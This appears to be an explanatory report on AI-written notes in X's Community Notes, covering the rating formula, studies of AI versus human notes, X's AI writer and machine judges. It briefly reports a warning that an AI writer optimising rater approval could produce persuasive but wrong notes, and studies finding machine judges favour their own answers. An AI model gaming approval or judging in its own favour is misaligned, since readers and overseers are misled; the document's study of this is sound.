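The largest live trial of these ideas is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Since September 2025, software has also been able to submit notes, but people still do all the rating. Raters see a label on the software's notes, and this label lets researchers compare votes on human and generated text without a detector to tell them apart.

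Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula, which predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this user is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. A computer finds the values that best fit millions of past ratings. The ratings don't include labels for which side each user is on, but *f*ᵤ closely matches the political left and right.

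In a simplified example, 80 raters on the left and 20 on the right judge three notes. The last column shows the rating the formula would predict for someone halfway between the two groups.

| Note | Left-wing raters who find it helpful | Right-wing raters who find it helpful | Share of all votes | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Plain and accurate | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
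| Polished, with an error nobody notices | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A simple count puts the partisan note first because the left has more raters. The formula puts that note last, as X intends, but it puts the polished note first, ten points ahead of the accurate one.

The formula can discount a preference only if it divides the raters. If the left enjoyed sarcasm and the right disliked it, the product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ would account for the difference in their ratings. But when both sides like tidy, confident prose, the whole advantage of writing that way goes into a note's helpfulness score. Removing that advantage would require outside information about which notes are true.

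Before software could submit notes to X's Community Notes, Li and colleagues, three of whom work on the program, warned that a system trained to raise its helpfulness score could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. They wrote that it could also settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and they expected more notes than people could rate.

### How raters have treated AI-written notes

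AI-written notes have done better than human ones on X's Community Notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, covers 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them to the public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that got a final verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful and 68.5% of the human ones.

However, the two groups wrote about different posts. AI writers could choose only from posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post, including those that few others would rate or think misleading. Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

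On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The gap was similar on the left but only about 0.01 on the right. When the same person had rated both kinds of note on one post, they gave them equal ratings 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases. This is a real advantage, but much smaller than the R Street Institute's figures suggest.

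Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings, which gives some idea of what they liked. The first two rows below come from people who found a note at least somewhat helpful, and the others from people who had reservations about it.

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
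| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI notes did better on sources and tone, while the small difference in "incorrect" ratings could be due to chance. They were also longer and harder to read by a standard formula, so raters weren't simply rewarding easy prose. The AI notes cited outlets with better ratings for factual reporting, although Li and Bakker could find ratings for only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human ones. Good sources are a sensible reason to trust a note if they support it, but the study didn't have experts check whether they did.

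The AI writer's most distinctive fault was correcting posts that needed no correction, such as jokes. A note fact-checking a joke can be accurate, neutral and well sourced but still useless. Raters noticed this fault easily, perhaps because they could see it without opening a link.

### Whether the notes are accurate

There is some evidence that the notes people see match the facts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined about 19,000 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate. But versions of Grok also write many of the notes, which may explain some of the agreement between the notes and Grok's verdicts.

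In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,268 human-written notes about health, half of which raters had found helpful and half unhelpful. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each note's sources were relevant and whether the note represented them faithfully. About 75% of the helpful notes passed both checks, compared with 44% of the unhelpful ones. The votes therefore contained information about accuracy, but about a quarter of the notes that raters found helpful failed at least one check.

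One approved note disputed a claim about vaccines and heart disease by linking to a page on heart disease that didn't mention vaccines. Anyone who opened the link could have seen the problem.

Wu and colleagues neither measured nor varied the notes' fluency, so their data don't establish their conclusion that voters often mistake fluency for accuracy. Voters who never open links would make the same mistakes with badly written notes. Two experts reviewed 89 of the approved notes that had failed on faithfulness, mainly to classify the errors, but they didn't examine a matching sample of notes that the model had passed.

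The researchers' remedy is to check relevance first, then correctness, and to ask about helpfulness only if a note passes both. A note that misrepresents its source fails no matter how well it is written. If a site averaged the three scores instead, good writing could make up for a false claim.

Earlier work gives better evidence about accuracy. Allen and colleagues found in 2024 that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That was before AI could submit notes, and notes on other subjects may be harder to get right.

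### Writers that learn from the raters

By June 2026, a single AI writer run by X's team produced 52% of the Community Notes that the public saw. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The system chooses posts that are likely to earn a helpful note. It uses two writing models, one of which has had extra training on what raters found helpful. Each drafts up to three notes, and the system keeps the one that another model expects raters to like best. Further filters reject notes that seem likely to fail. Once a note has three ratings, the system can delete it if the early signs are bad.

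X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit, based on its recent success with raters. The writer's score is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number that have had a fair chance of being rated. A writer can submit 50 notes a day with a score of 10%, and 500 with a score of 20%. This limit is better targeted than Stack Overflow's waiting time, because it slows down writers with poor records while letting those with good records post freely.

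But success means approval by raters, so the limit, like the training, encourages writers to seek approval. The limit does not discourage the kinds of error that raters miss. X has some safeguards. Before a new AI writer's notes can go to raters, at least 95% of its recent notes must contain working links, and the team's own writer compares pictures in a post with those in the source. Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and use of raters' time, but did not grade the notes for accuracy.

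The share of notes written by AI rose quickly. The Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI writers wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. When many people write notes, their blind spots differ, but a fault in one system that writes half the notes can appear on thousands of posts, and raters who miss it once will probably miss it again.

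Ratings are also scarce. In the R Street Institute's data, about 72% of AI notes and 80% of human notes still had no verdict. Including ratings of notes that failed, there were 908 ratings for each human note that X displayed and 304 for each AI note displayed. If a rating takes a minute and a half, as the institute assumes, that is about 23 hours of volunteers' time per displayed human note and under eight per displayed AI note.

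More raters wouldn't clear the whole queue. Of roughly 22,500 AI notes without a verdict, only 7,040 lacked enough ratings. X's formula held back the rest because their support came mostly from one political side. The R Street Institute recommends showing raters notes from writers with a good record first, and estimates that this could nearly double the number of AI notes on display. The estimate assumes that the unrated notes are as good as the rated ones, which may not be true if raters skip weaker notes.

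X has tried asking people for corrections as well as votes. In its Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, raters suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and the notes' helpfulness scores rose most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim.

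People can use a suggestion of that kind to tell the writer what is wrong, which they can't do with a vote. Suggestions also take more effort than votes, and too few people took part. Collaborative notes reached the public less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, although they mostly dealt with posts that neither had covered. Improvement was again measured by raters' approval, so a revision rated more helpful wasn't necessarily more accurate.

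### Machine judges

A site could also use a language model to check some of the answers. A model can grade an answer in seconds, so checking could come closer to keeping up with writing. In the experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each on grading, at a total cost of $6,480.

How well machine judges agree with people depends on the task. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), scores from a judge based on Claude Opus 4.5 correlated strongly (0.84) with human ratings of how well AI models had behaved in 50 conversations. But in *GitSearch* (2026), GPT-5.2's scores for 300 fact-checking notes had a correlation of only 0.45 with people's ratings of their helpfulness. Agreement with people is also a poor test of a judge meant to catch errors that people miss.

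Using several models doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. For *Too Late to Prune* (2026), ten models from five families scored teams' creative proposals. Their scores were consistent with one another and, like human raters' scores, showed that access to an AI assistant helped. The human scores also depended on when the teams had that access, but the models' scores showed no such difference. Human scores fell by 0.179 points for each extra proposal a team submitted, nearly three times as much as the models' scores did.

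Writers may adapt to what they expect a machine to rate highly. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, people who knew that AI would judge their captions wrote longer ones, which were worse than other captions of the same length. The share using outside tools rose from about 10% to 20%. If writers on a question-and-answer site reacted the same way, a machine judge would bring in more of the long, generated answers it was supposed to check.

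Machine judges also favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models each rank eight answers to medical questions, including one of their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average, even those whose answers were among the weakest. On a site where one model writes many of the answers and also judges them, its answers would have an advantage over human ones even if they were no better.

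Machine judges can also prefer generated text to good human writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models wrote a missing section of a published paper, and machine judges chose the model's version over the expert's in 63.5 to 84.6% of comparisons. The two versions were about the same length, so length can't explain the result. The researchers assumed the published version was better, which is reasonable for carefully chosen papers but won't be true every time. When they adjusted the grading criteria to agree with human experts, the judges preferred the experts' writing. The adjustment required a collection of human work that the researchers already had good reason to think was better.
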